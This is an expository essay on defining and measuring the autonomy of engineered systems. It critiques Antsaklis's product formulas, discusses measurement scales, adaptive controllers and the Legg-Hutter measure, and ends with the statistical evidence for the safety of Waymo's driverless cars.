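Sifakis says that a chess-playing robot faces no uncertainty, because it can see the whole board. Under Definition 1, however, the opponent's play is an uncertainty, because the robot doesn't know the opponent's next move and that move can decide whether it wins. By that definition, the robot is autonomous with respect to winning only against opponents it can reliably beat.

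### Autonomous with respect to something

Critics can object that Definition 1 makes everything autonomous. A rock would count because it stays where it is despite a light breeze, and a music box would count if U is empty because it plays its tune. Antsaklis similarly remarks that "anything can be optimal with respect to something".

The objection is correct, but it mainly counts against using the word "autonomous" alone. Every watch is waterproof to some depth, if only a millimetre, yet "waterproof to 50 metres" is a useful claim because it can be false. Similarly, a single winter of tests could refute the claim that "this car can cross Oslo in January without a driver". The rock is autonomous too, but its autonomy is uninteresting because people don't need machines for staying still in a breeze.

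Definition 1 doesn't set a minimum number of goals or uncertainties that a system must manage before people may call it autonomous without qualification, so a legislator who wants a statute to cover "autonomous vehicles" has to choose the threshold. A company can also make an autonomy claim easier to meet by narrowing U to dry roads and daylight. The definition can't prevent this, but if the company states U openly, its customers can see what it has left out.

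### Competence and independence

A more serious objection is that the definition measures a system's competence, not its independence. For example, an AI agent might be able to do a whole job alone but have instructions to ask for approval at each step. Feng and colleagues would class its autonomy as low, because they go by what its designers intended. Under Definition 1 it can have high autonomy, because the definition concerns what a system is capable of.

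Definition 1, however, requires competence without help from outside the system. A remote-controlled surgical robot can perform delicate operations while a surgeon guides it, but if the surgeon is outside the system's boundary, the robot may not be able to complete any of them by itself. Competence without help is capable autonomy, as distinct from granted or exercised autonomy, so a driverless car's autonomy under Definition 1 stays the same if its owner forbids it to drive at night.

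Goodrich and colleagues distinguish capability from independence. They measure independence by "fulfillment", the share of a system's possible courses of action that reach the goal without help. Suppose a thermostat succeeds in all 10 of its possible courses and a delivery robot in 900 out of 1,000. The thermostat's fulfillment is 1 and the robot's is 0.9. They use this distinction to explain why a thermostat, which needs no help but can do very little, seems autonomous in one way and not in another. Under Definition 1, a system either manages a given G and U without help or it doesn't, and its degree of autonomy depends on how many such pairs it can manage. The robot can therefore rank high even though it sometimes needs help.

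Independence from help is also different from independence from authority. Antsaklis and colleagues wanted the crew or ground controllers to keep ultimate override control of their spacecraft and its autonomous activities to be highly visible to them. A spacecraft that ignored an order to stop wouldn't be any more autonomous under Definition 1, since ignoring orders doesn't help it reach more goals under more uncertainties. A machine's degree of autonomy under this definition therefore doesn't show whether people can still stop it.

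## Turning goals and uncertainties into a single number

Antsaklis's definition doesn't rank some pairs of systems, such as a delivery robot that can get round blocked pavements and one that can drive in snow. If each robot had a single score, anyone could compare them. Antsaklis proposes several formulas for such a score in his 2020 paper. The formulas are easy to apply once the analyst has numbers to put into them, but those numbers are hard to justify.

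### The formulas

The basic formula is

L = M_G × M_U

where L is the level of autonomy, M_G is a measure of the goals the system achieves, and M_U is a measure of the uncertainties under which it achieves them. M_G should reflect the number, importance and complexity of the goals, and M_U the number, size and frequency of the uncertainties. Suppose an analyst gives the goal of holding a steady speed a score of 2, and gives the hills and winds that an ordinary cruise control can handle a score of 3. Its level is then 6. If a version with a camera handles steeper hills and scores 5 for uncertainty, its level is 10. Antsaklis doesn't give a procedure for choosing these scores.

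He then writes the same formula in terms that control engineers use:

L = P × R

Performance, P, is a particular measure of the goals, and robustness, R, is a particular measure of the uncertainties. At a fixed level of autonomy, L, higher performance means lower robustness, which Antsaklis thinks raises interesting questions about fundamental limits. If L is 24, for example, a system with a performance of 4 has a robustness of 6, and one with a performance of 8 has a robustness of 3. This arithmetic doesn't show that doubling a real car's performance would halve its robustness, because the car's L might change too. Antsaklis gives a better example of the trade-off, in which engineers stabilize a system and then add a controller that makes it follow a target. The system achieves one more goal, but it may cope with a smaller range of uncertainties while following the target, which engineers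 can test.

His third formula replaces uncertainty with human or mechanical help. Definition 2 allows a system some outside help, which Antsaklis writes as a set of interventions, I. The system counts as autonomous, given that help, if it reaches every one of its goals "assisted by just the interventions I". The fewer interventions it needs for the same goals, the more autonomous it is. Antsaklis considers this equivalent to Definition 1, which concerns goals achieved under uncertainty without help. To connect the two, he assumes that the measure of interventions, M_I, is inversely proportional to the measure of uncertainties:

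M_I × M_U = 1

Substituting 1/M_I for M_U in the basic formula gives

L = M_G / M_I

The assumption fails for one of his examples, the driverless airport train. The train needs very little intervention, so M_I might be 0.1. M_U would then have to be 10, the score he gives to a car that can drive anywhere a person can. Yet he uses the train as an example of a system that faces few uncertainties. A low M_I can therefore reflect an easy task rather than a capable system.

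The formula does no better when every system faces the same conditions. Suppose a road has ten steep hills, and the driver has to help on any hill the cruise control can't manage. One car manages eight hills and needs help on two, while another manages five and needs help on five. The product of the two numbers is 16 for the first car and 25 for the second, but the sum is ten for both because either the car or the driver handles each hill. Antsaklis similarly writes that a driver can take care of some disturbances and leave the system with a smaller set. That description suggests subtracting the interventions from the total, but his formula takes a reciprocal.

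Finally, he proposes entropy, H, as the measure of uncertainty, which makes the level L = M_G × H.

### Two sets of scores for the same cars

In an appendix, Antsaklis applies the formulas to the six SAE levels, which describe how a driver and a car share the driving. He assumes that the goal at every level is to drive as well as a person under any normal road conditions, and sets M_G to 10 throughout. He raises M_U in roughly even steps from 0.1 at Level 0 to 10 at Level 5. M_U × M_G and M_G / M_I give the same results if M_I is 1/M_U, but he adds that he could have used different values for M_I, falling in roughly even steps from 10 to 0.1.

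| SAE level | M_U | M_I, as 1/M_U | Level of autonomy | M_I, in even steps | Level of autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 10 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 20 | 8 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.25 | 40 | 6 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.17 | 60 | 4 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.125 | 80 | 2 | 5 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.1 | 100 | 0.1 | 100 |

Both sets of scores rank the same cars in the same order, but the ratios between levels differ. With even steps of uncertainty, a car becomes 20 times as autonomous between Levels 0 and 1, and only 1.25 times as autonomous between Levels 4 and 5. With even steps of intervention, the first ratio is 1.25 and the second is 20. An engineer using the scores to decide which improvement mattered most would therefore pick the step to Level 1 in the first case and the step to Level 5 in the second.

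Antsaklis acknowledges that the constant in M_I × M_U "takes on different values" under the alternative scores. If M_U is unchanged, the product is 1 at Level 0, then 16, 24, 24, 16, and 1 at Level 5, so the two formulas for L no longer agree. The evenly spaced intervention scores are close to 10 − M_U, so they fit the example of the ten hills better than the reciprocal does.

The top score is also arbitrary. A Level 5 car needs no intervention from a driver, so its M_I should arguably be 0, but the formula would then divide by zero. Antsaklis uses 0.1, which he describes as minimum or no intervention. If he had used 0.01, the car would have scored 1,000.

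None of these values comes from testing a car, and SAE International acknowledges in J3016 that nobody can specify tests that would conclusively verify a feature's level. The levels also don't correspond closely to uncertainty. The table gives an M_U of 8 to a Level 4 shuttle in a dry car park and 4 to a Level 2 system that works on most of a country's motorways.

### What ordinal scores can show

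Both columns are legitimate because the SAE levels provide, at most, an order. Numbers on an *ordinal scale* show only which item ranks higher, so an analyst can replace them with any others in the same order. The psychologist S. S. Stevens, who introduced this classification in the 1940s, also described *nominal* scales, on which numbers are just labels. According to *Representational Measurement Theory*, his example was the numbers on football players. SAE International calls its own levels nominal, because a higher level doesn't imply better or more sophisticated technology, and it forbids fractional levels such as 2.5. Calling them nominal seems a little strict, since the levels do rank features by how much a driver has to do, at least up to Level 4.

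Even an ordinal scale doesn't justify averages. Suppose one company has three Level 3 cars, and another has a Level 0, a Level 2 and a Level 5 car. With even steps of uncertainty, the first company's cars average 60 and the second's 47. With even steps of intervention, they average 2.5 and 34.2, so the ranking reverses for the same cars. Comparing medians would be safe, because the middle car is Level 3 in one fleet and Level 2 in the other, whatever numbers the analyst assigns to the levels.

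Multiplying ordinal scores causes the same trouble. In a failure mode and effects analysis, a team scores each possible failure from 1 to 10 for how severe it is, how often it occurs and how hard it is to detect, then multiplies the three scores to get a "risk priority number". Maisano, Franceschini and Antonelli (2020), in *dP-FMEA*, object that this number is "not a meaningful measure", because all three scales are ordinal. They reproduce a car-industry table in which an occurrence score of 5 means a failure rate of about 0.05% and a score of 10 means about 10%, so doubling the score represents a rate about 200 times as high. A failure with a severity of 8 and an occurrence of 5 gets the same risk priority number as one with a severity of 4 and an occurrence of 10, if both are equally hard to detect, but this tie comes from the way the scales are numbered.

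Bioprocess Online's *Is It Time To Say Goodbye To FMEA Risk Priority Number (RPN)* reports that in April 2019, American and German car-industry bodies replaced the risk priority number with a table that assigns one of three priorities to each combination of scores. Somebody still has to judge which combinations are worst, but engineers can read and dispute each entry. The same approach might suit autonomy if a group of buyers could agree which combinations of goals and uncertainties they cared about.

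### One goal or two?

Even with a perfect scale for uncertainty, the analyst would still have to decide how to count goals. Keeping a car in its lane at 65 miles per hour could count as one goal or two. Antsaklis describes staying in a lane at constant speed as "the goal" of a car and its driver, but elsewhere he treats keeping a distance from the car ahead as a goal in addition to holding a speed. If each goal scores 1 and M_U is 4, the car's level is 4 with one goal and 8 with two. The analyst could also split "hold 65" into two goals, staying above 64 and staying below 66, which would raise the level to 12.

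The analyst can prevent this by dividing a fixed score among the parts of a goal, so that splitting a goal does not change the total. Lane-keeping and speed might get half a point each. If the speed goal is then split in two, each part gets a quarter. But the level of autonomy depends entirely on the weights, and the designers of scoring schemes for unmanned vehicles also found that somebody has to choose them.

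Antsaklis says that the measure should reflect importance, which may depend on existing priorities. His example is a system that has to follow a target. If following it within a few seconds has a higher priority than approaching it gradually, a system that can only approach it gradually is less autonomous with respect to the more urgent goal. This makes sense for a customer who needs the quick response, but it also means that the system's level of autonomy can drop when the customer's priorities change, even if its behavior stays the same.

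Goals also overlap. If "arrive" and "arrive by nine o'clock" are both counted as goals, a car that arrives by nine is rewarded twice for one trip. Because M_G is supposed to reflect complexity, it can also include some of the same difficulties as M_U. For example, crossing a city is a complex goal partly because pedestrians step into the road. If the analyst raises M_G for that reason and then counts pedestrians in M_U, the pedestrians contribute twice to the product.

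### Which result to report

Most systems can manage several combinations of goals and uncertainties. Imagine a farm robot that can do a few simple jobs in almost any weather, or many jobs on calm, dry days. An analyst scores its possible combinations as follows:

| Conditions | M_G | M_U | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost any weather | 2 | 9 | 18 |
| Ordinary weather | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| Calm, dry days | 8 | 2 | 16 |

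The analyst needs a rule for choosing one of the robot's three possible levels of autonomy. Antsaklis first considers the largest set of goals a system can achieve and the largest set of uncertainties under which it can achieve them, which would give this robot a level of 16. But to find a system's maximum level, he then recommends varying the goals, finding the largest set of uncertainties for each set of goals, and taking the highest product, which is 25 for this robot.

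Taking the maximum is a clear rule, but it can mislead a buyer. Suppose a rival robot scores (2, 9), (5, 4) and (8, 3). Its products are 18, 20 and 24, so its maximum of 24 ranks it below the first robot. A farmer who needs all the jobs done would still prefer the rival, because it can do them under more uncertainty. The ranking doesn't show this because the first robot's maximum comes from a different set of jobs. Listing all three combinations would show that the first robot is better in ordinary weather and the rival at doing many jobs.

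The winning combination also depends on the scale. If M_U is ordinal, the analyst may replace its scores of 2, 5 and 9 with 2, 5 and 15. The first robot's best result is then 30, for doing a few simple jobs in almost any weather. If the rival's scores of 3 and 4 stay as they are, its best result is also 30, for the same jobs, so the robots tie even though neither has changed.

### More entropy or less?

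Antsaklis's section on entropy appears to contradict itself. He writes that if two systems achieve the same goals, the one with higher entropy is more autonomous because it achieves them under greater uncertainty. He then says that when goals vary, reducing entropy makes more goals possible and so increases autonomy.

The formula L = M_G × H doesn't determine whether the autonomy level L rises or falls when entropy H falls, because the goal score M_G may rise at the same time. If entropy drops from 4 bits to 2 and the goal score rises from 3 to 5, the level falls from 12 to 10. If the goal score rises to 7, the level increases to 14. At zero entropy, the level is always 0, however many goals the system achieves, even though Antsaklis expects a very large set of goals to be achievable in that case.

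The two statements use "entropy" differently. In the first, it means how much uncertainty a system can cope with, and in the second, how much is present. Since Definition 1 concerns what a system is capable of, only the uncertainty it can cope with should count towards its level of autonomy. On that reading, a system that can cope with higher entropy while pursuing the same goals is more autonomous. The lower entropy in the second statement makes goals easier to reach but doesn't change the system's level of autonomy. For example, a car may reach more destinations on a clear day than in fog, but its capabilities are the same in both conditions.

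### When two factors can be multiplied

Multiplying two factors can be legitimate. An object's mass, for example, is its volume times its density. In 1964, the psychologist R. Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey worked out how an observer can justify such a formula without starting from numbers. Their theory, *conjoint measurement*, uses only comparisons between combinations of two factors, such as whether people prefer a large reward after a long delay or a small one immediately. If the comparisons meet certain conditions, the observer can assign a number to each reward size and each delay so that adding the two numbers reproduces every comparison.

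The same conditions also justify multiplication, because exponentials turn sums into products:

exp(a + x) = exp(a) × exp(x)

To apply the theory to autonomy, judges would compare pairs of goals and uncertainties and say which pair takes more autonomy to manage. *Representational Measurement Theory* gives the main conditions, which amount to the following here:

- *Comparability*: the judges can rank any two pairs, or call them equal, and their rankings are consistent.
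- *Independence*: if one goal ranks above another under some uncertainty, it ranks at least as high under every other uncertainty. The same holds for two uncertainties when the goal changes. On a graph with one line for each goal, the lines never cross.
- *The Thomsen condition*: certain ties imply other ties. Suppose delivering 20 parcels on an ordinary street ties with delivering 10 on a crowded one, and delivering 10 on a quiet street ties with delivering 5 on an ordinary one. Delivering 20 on a quiet street must then tie with delivering 5 on a crowded one.

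There are also more technical conditions, which ensure among other things that no difference in one factor is infinitely large compared with another.

Even comparability requires more than Definition 1, which doesn't rank snow against blocked pavements. Judges could rank them by their own preferences, but a town and a ski resort might disagree.

Independence is a worse problem, because which uncertainties matter depends on the goal. Suppose a driverless car's goal is either to keep its cabin at 20°C or to arrive by nine, and that the outside temperature affects only the cabin and the traffic affects only the journey. If only the temperature is uncertain, keeping the cabin at 20°C takes more autonomy, because the designers could have programmed the whole journey in advance. If only the traffic is uncertain, arriving by nine takes more autonomy, because the heater could follow a fixed programme.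 The lines on the graph cross because the order of the two goals depends on which factor is uncertain.

A little algebra shows why this rules out multiplication. Let g be the score for a goal and u the score for an uncertainty, with all scores above zero. Reproducing the two comparisons would require

g(cabin) × u(temperature) > g(arrival) × u(temperature)

g(arrival) × u(traffic) > g(cabin) × u(traffic)

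Dividing the first line by u(temperature) gives g(cabin) > g(arrival). Dividing the second by u(traffic) gives g(arrival) > g(cabin). Both can't be true, so no choice of scores will work.

Antsaklis could reply that he counts only relevant uncertainties, so traffic doesn't belong in U when the goal is a warm cabin. But conjoint measurement needs every combination of goal and uncertainty, and this reply removes some of them. He could also let the score for traffic depend on the goal, so that it is high for arriving on time and close to zero for heating the cabin. That avoids the contradiction, but if the uncertainty score can change with every goal, an analyst can write down any levels and then choose scores that multiply to give them, so the formula no longer constrains how goals and uncertainties combine.

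Multiplication may still work for some narrow families of tasks. A delivery robot faces much the same pedestrians whether it carries 5 parcels or 20, so the order of the goals might well stay the same on every street. Judges could check this, and then check the ties. Even if every condition held, the comparisons wouldn't fully determine the scores, because raising every score to the same power would fit them equally well. Squaring, for example, would turn levels of 20 and 40 into 400 and 1,600, so one robot would be twice as autonomous as the other on the first scale and four times as autonomous on the second.

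### Keeping the goals fixed

The formula works best if every system has the same goals. M_G is then the same positive number for all of them, so it can't affect their order, and the system that copes with more uncertainty always gets the higher level. It no longer matters how the analyst counts goals, whether speed is more important than lane-keeping, or which combination produces the highest product. The goals also determine which uncertainties are relevant, so the analyst has a single list for all the systems.

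Antsaklis mostly uses the formula to compare systems that have the same goal. He compares an ordinary feedback controller, whose settings stay the same, with an adaptive controller, which adjusts its settings as the system it controls changes. Both have the goal of keeping the system stable, but the adaptive controller can do so despite larger changes in the system, so it is more autonomous. He says such comparisons are perhaps straightforward but become more complex when the goals differ. Even when he scores the SAE levels, he assumes the same goal throughout, though he gives no evidence that cars at the lower levels can achieve it by themselves.

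Suppose two cruise controls must both hold 65 and differ only in that one can manage any climb up to 5% and the other any climb up to 8%. An analyst could score them 5 and 8, or 25 and 64. The second ranks higher either way, because it can manage every hill the first can and some steeper ones. Any measure that gives larger sets of hills higher scores will produce the same ranking. The scores don't show how much more autonomous the second is, but a buyer can compare the two gradients directly.

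An engineer can use the formula like a checklist for improving a design. A system becomes more autonomous if the engineer adds a goal without narrowing the conditions it can handle, or widens those conditions without giving up a goal. Antsaklis suggests widening them through feedback, learning, planning and failure detection. The engineer can tell that either change is an improvement without calculating anything, but a design that gains a goal and handles a narrower range of conditions needs a closer look.

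Even with the goals fixed, some systems can't be ranked directly. If one cruise control can manage steeper hills and another stronger headwinds, neither range contains the other, and a single score again depends on what gradient the analyst treats as equal to a given headwind. The equations for the simplified car provide this conversion, because a headwind slows it by the same amount as a certain increase in gradient, but snow and blocked pavements have no such common unit.

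## Measuring the range of uncertainties a system can handle

If engineers have an equation for a system and know which number in it is uncertain, they can often calculate exactly which values of that number the system can handle. Antsaklis suggests treating a system's degree of autonomy as the size of its operating region, the range of conditions in which it safely pursues its goal by itself. Comparing regions for one fixed goal avoids the problems of his product formula, but it is hard to say how big a region is, even for very simple systems.

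### A controller that adapts

Suppose a chemical reactor is x degrees away from its target temperature. The reaction speeds up as it gets hotter, so errors tend to grow, and a controller corrects them by heating or cooling:

dx/dt = ax + u

Here dx/dt is the rate at which the error changes, u is the controller's correction, and a is the rate at which an uncorrected error grows. Nobody knows a in advance. The goal is to bring the error back to zero.

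A fixed controller might use the rule u = −3x. The error then follows dx/dt = (a − 3)x, so it shrinks to zero if and only if a is below 3. If a is 5, the error grows without limit.

An adaptive controller adjusts the strength of its own response:

u = −kx

dk/dt = x²

The number k, which engineers call the gain, rises for as long as there is any error. Once k exceeds a, the error starts to shrink, and k levels off. For example, let a be 5, with an initial error of 1 and an initial gain of 0. Combining the equations gives

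x² = 1 + 10k − k²

The right-hand side falls to zero at k = 5 + √26, so the gain settles near 10.1 and the error disappears. The same calculation works for every value of a. The adaptive controller can therefore handle every reactor the fixed one can and many others, so it is more autonomous with respect to this goal.

However, the error first rises to about 5.1 degrees, because the gain takes time to grow large enough. In general, the error peaks at √(1 + a²) if a is positive. The ranking therefore reverses if the goal also requires the error never to exceed 2 degrees. The adaptive controller then succeeds only when a is at most 1.7, while the fixed controller still handles every a below 3, because its error never rises above the initial 1 degree.

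A constant disturbance causes a different problem. Suppose a leaking steam valve heats the reactor by an extra degree per second, so that dx/dt = ax + u + 1. If a is 1, the fixed controller's error settles at half a degree. The adaptive controller can't hold the error at zero, because with zero error it would apply no correction and the valve would keep heating the reactor. Some error remains, so k never stops growing. If a is 0, k is roughly the cube root of 3t after t seconds, or 14 after a thousand seconds and 144 after a million.

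The growing gain can make the reactor unstable, because real controllers act on slightly old measurements. With a delay of a tenth of a second and a = 0, the error shrinks as k grows, until k passes 15.7 after about 21 minutes. The temperature then starts to swing, which makes k grow faster, and the rule has no way to lower k again.

An engineer might therefore require both the error and the gain to stay within finite limits. Neither controller now covers everything the other does:

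| Conditions | Fixed controller | Adaptive controller |
|---|---|---|
| a below 3, no disturbance | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| a above 3, no disturbance | Fails | Succeeds |
| a below 3, constant disturbance | Succeeds | Fails |
| a above 3, constant disturbance | Fails | Fails |

In the early 1980s, Charles Rohrs and colleagues at MIT showed that well-known adaptive controllers could become unstable when a small, persistent disturbance combined with fast effects that the design equations left out. One common remedy is to let the gain leak away, for instance with dk/dt = x² − 0.1k. The gain then stays bounded and the controller can handle more kinds of uncertainty, but it no longer removes the error completely. With a equal to 5 and no disturbance, it leaves an error of about 0.7 degrees.

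### Margins and percentages

For a fixed controller, engineers usually describe the range with *robustness margins*. A margin is how far one quantity can move from its design value before the system becomes unstable. Suppose the designer of the fixed controller expects a to be 1 and the delay to be zero. With no delay, a can rise by 2 before the controller fails. With a at 1, the longest delay it can tolerate is 0.44 seconds, from the formula

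T = arccos(a/3) / √(9 − a²)

where T is the delay in seconds.

The controller can't handle a delay of 0.4 seconds when a is 2, even though each value is within its own margin, because the formula gives a limit of 0.38 seconds for that value of a. Margins measured one at a time can therefore overstate what a system can handle, just as separate tests in snow and on blocked pavements would overstate what a delivery robot could do with both at once. An engineer can avoid this mistake by drawing the whole region of safe combinations, which is easy for two unknowns but gets much harder as their number grows.

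The size of the region, as a percentage, depends on which quantity we measure. If a can be anything from 0 to 10, the fixed controller covers the values from 0 to 3, or 30% of the range. But another engineer might measure a² instead, which runs from 0 to 100. The same controller then covers the values from 0 to 9, which is only 9% of the range.

Engineers can have good reasons to prefer a². For a stick balanced on its end, for example, the square of its toppling rate is inversely proportional to its length. An engineer who measures sticks by length and one who measures them by toppling rate will disagree about what percentage of sticks a controller can balance. People who score terrain or weather for unmanned vehicles must make a similar choice of units.

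Without a disturbance, the adaptive controller covers 100% of the range in either unit, so the choice of unit affects only how much better it is than the fixed controller. The unit doesn't matter at all if the engineer knows how often each value occurs. If 90% of a company's reactors have an a below 3, the fixed controller works in 90% of them, whether the engineer records a or a². This figure is useful to the company, but it would change if the company bought different reactors.

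### Having enough responses

A controller also needs enough different responses. W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and a founder of cybernetics (the study of control in animals and machines), called this the *law of requisite variety* in the 1950s.

Suppose rain adds between 1 and 8 litres to a tank each day, in whole litres, and a pump can remove 1, 3, 5 or 7 litres. The goal is to return the tank to its original level. The best the pump can do is this:

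| Litres added by rain | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Litres removed by the pump | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Litres left over | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

With eight disturbances and four responses, the pump must use the same response for at least two amounts of rain, which leave the tank at different levels. At least 8/4 = 2 outcomes therefore remain, however the pump is programmed. In bits, the rain has a variety of 3 and the pump a variety of 2, which leaves at least 1 bit in the outcomes. Four responses are enough if the goal allows an extra litre in the tank; otherwise the pump needs eight.

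The law applies only if the same response produces different outcomes for different disturbances, a condition that people often leave out. The pump meets this condition, since removing 3 litres after a heavy shower leaves more water than removing 3 litres after a light one. An overflow pipe at the right height drains whatever the rain adds, so a single response deals with all eight disturbances and the law doesn't apply. Similarly, a driverless car can stop for a suitcase, a deer or a child without having a separate response for each.

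Counting a system's responses is therefore a poor way to measure the range of uncertainties it can handle. The law gives a limit on what some systems can achieve, and it is most useful for showing that a design can't work. For example, if a pump has four settings but must handle eight situations that each need a different one, an engineer can tell without a test that the design will fail.

### Weighting environments by simplicity

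Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, two AI researchers, proposed in 2007 a way to score an agent across every environment a computer could simulate. In simplified notation, the score is

Υ = Σ 2⁻ᴷ × V

where the sum runs over all the environments. V is the total reward the agent can expect in an environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the environment. Simple environments therefore count for more. One with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 30-bit program has a weight of about a billionth, so success in the simpler one counts about a million times as much.

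This weighting makes it possible to add up performance across infinitely many environments. It also tends to give high scores to agents that try simple explanations before complicated ones, which is a reasonable strategy for an agent that doesn't know which environment it is in. But nobody can compute the score exactly, because no general procedure finds the shortest program. The weights also depend on the programming language, so changing the language can change the ranking of two agents.

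Molina cites Legg and Hutter's idea that intelligence depends on how diverse an agent's tasks are as well as how well it does them, and says that this diversity is difficult to evaluate in practice. He also says that somebody has to choose the tasks and weights for indexes that combine the results of several AI tests, and that there is no consensus on how to choose them.

Legg and Hutter meant their formula as a measure of intelligence, and it would be a poor measure of autonomy. A city street in heavy rain takes a very long program to describe, so driving there safely would add almost nothing to a car's score. A car buyer would want roughly the opposite weighting. Antsaklis's definition rules out outside help, but the formula has no term for it. A robot would get the same score if a person secretly chose all of its actions by remote control, as long as the actions were the same. The analyst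 also can't choose the goals, because each environment comes with its own rewards, so a thermostat could keep a house at exactly 20°C through any winter and still score close to zero.

### Conditions nobody listed

The reactor has one unknown number and the tank has eight possible amounts of rain, but nobody can list everything that might happen on a public road. Car makers deal with this partly by stating an operational design domain, which is the closest thing a driverless car has to a published list of the uncertainties it can handle. It might cover certain districts of a city, roads with a speed limit of up to 45 miles per hour, and any weather except snow.

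The list is incomplete even within the domain. "City streets in rain" includes blocked drains, fallen branches and police officers directing traffic by hand. The designer has stated the conditions in which the car should work, but not everything that can happen in them.

Rakow (2023), in *Framing Relevance for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, proposes a formal method for working out what a car needs to know. A set of observations and background knowledge is relevant if removing any part of it would make the car do worse. At a pedestrian crossing, the colour of people's shirts is irrelevant. The number of people matters only if the car is trying to save time, since a large group takes longer to cross and a detour might be quicker. But the method needs a model of the world, which designers might build from databases of traffic scenarios, and Rakow acknowledges that no such model will match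 reality. She leaves robustness against the unknown to later work.

One such gap appeared in Texas on 20 April 2026, when an empty robotaxi belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, drove into deep floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit. ABC7 News' *Waymo recalls over 3,500 vehicles after robotaxi entered flooded Texas road* (2026) quotes the regulator's explanation that on faster roads the car "may slow but not stop" when it detects water it may be unable to cross. So the designers had considered floods, and the car could detect the water and responded to it, but not strongly enough.

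Waymo tightened its weather-related limits and updated its maps while its engineers worked on a permanent fix, according to The Next Web's *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis after a vehicle drove into a flooded road* (2026). Tighter limits reduce a car's granted autonomy without improving its ability to handle floods, so that the company no longer sends it into conditions beyond its capable autonomy.

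I. J. Good developed a way to estimate how much a list is missing from an idea of Alan Turing's. Suppose a fleet of cars records 10,000 unusual events, and 50 kinds of event have occurred exactly once. The chance that the next unusual event will be of a new kind is then about 50/10,000, or 0.5%. If many kinds have occurred only once, there are probably many more to come. The method works only while the cars keep driving in the same mix of conditions, so a company can't use it to predict how often new kinds of event will occur in a new city. It also doesn't show whether the next new event will be harmless, such as a man in a costume, or dangerous, such as a collapsed bridge.

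### How much a clean record proves

Testers can also ignore the list and count failures. If a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, its chance of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

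For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. If the true failure rate were higher than 3/n, there would be less than a 5% chance of seeing n trials without a failure. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons for samples of more than 30 patients. A surgeon who has done 60 operations without a certain complication can't rule out a rate of 5%.

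Fatal car crashes are so rare that measuring their rate requires enormous driving distances. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, took the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as its benchmark. A fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

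That is the easiest case, because it assumes no deaths. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles by the same kind of calculation. Estimating the fatality rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same hundred cars. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone can't demonstrate safety before cars go on sale, and that developers also need other methods.

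Simulation is one way to measure this range. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its own software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Engineers can simulate rare events as often as they like, but only events that somebody already knows about.

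The rule of three also assumes that every mile is an independent trial with the same chance of failure. Driverless fleets fit this assumption badly because all the cars run similar software. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* reports that regulators estimated that all 3,791 recalled cars had the flooding defect. A single storm could have triggered the defect in hundreds of them in one afternoon.

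Waymo combines the miles driven by all its software versions because dividing them would leave too few for each comparison. This is a sensible way to judge the company's overall record, but a new version could contain a new fault that couldn't have appeared in the miles driven by older versions.

A clean record is also weaker evidence about conditions the system rarely encountered. Suppose a fleet drives a million miles without a failure, and only 1,000 of those miles involve standing water. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 failures per million miles overall, but 3 per 1,000 miles in standing water. Driving more miles on dry roads would lower the overall bound but not the bound for standing water.

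### The record of driverless taxis

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The service is still growing. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September.

The total is very close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but passing that number won't show whether the cars cause fewer deaths. The 275 million applies to a fleet with no deaths, and it is based on a human fatality rate averaged over all roads and vehicles in the country. Waymo's comparisons cover city streets, where the human rate may be different. Waymo says it hasn't yet driven far enough to test for a difference in fatal crashes.

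Serious injuries are more common than deaths, so the evidence about them is much stronger. Waymo's figures imply that its cars were in about 3 crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, while average human drivers would have been in about 58 over the same distance on similar streets. For crashes with any injury, the figures are about 183 and 1,024. Waymo publishes these comparisons itself, but its own crash counts come from reports it must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator, and other researchers can check them.

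The results are less conclusive for individual cities. Waymo had no serious-injury crashes in three of them, so the rule of three gives an upper limit for its rate in each:

| City | Driverless miles | Upper limit from the rule of three, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.35 | 0.22 |

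Waymo's crash rate in Los Angeles is almost certainly lower than the human rate. Its perfect record in Atlanta is only weak evidence of a lower rate there, because cars that crashed as often as human drivers would have had about a 15% chance of the same record.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a separate study by researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, used a different method. The researchers read descriptions of crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, they counted 64 crashes involving Waymo's cars that met this standard, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same areas.

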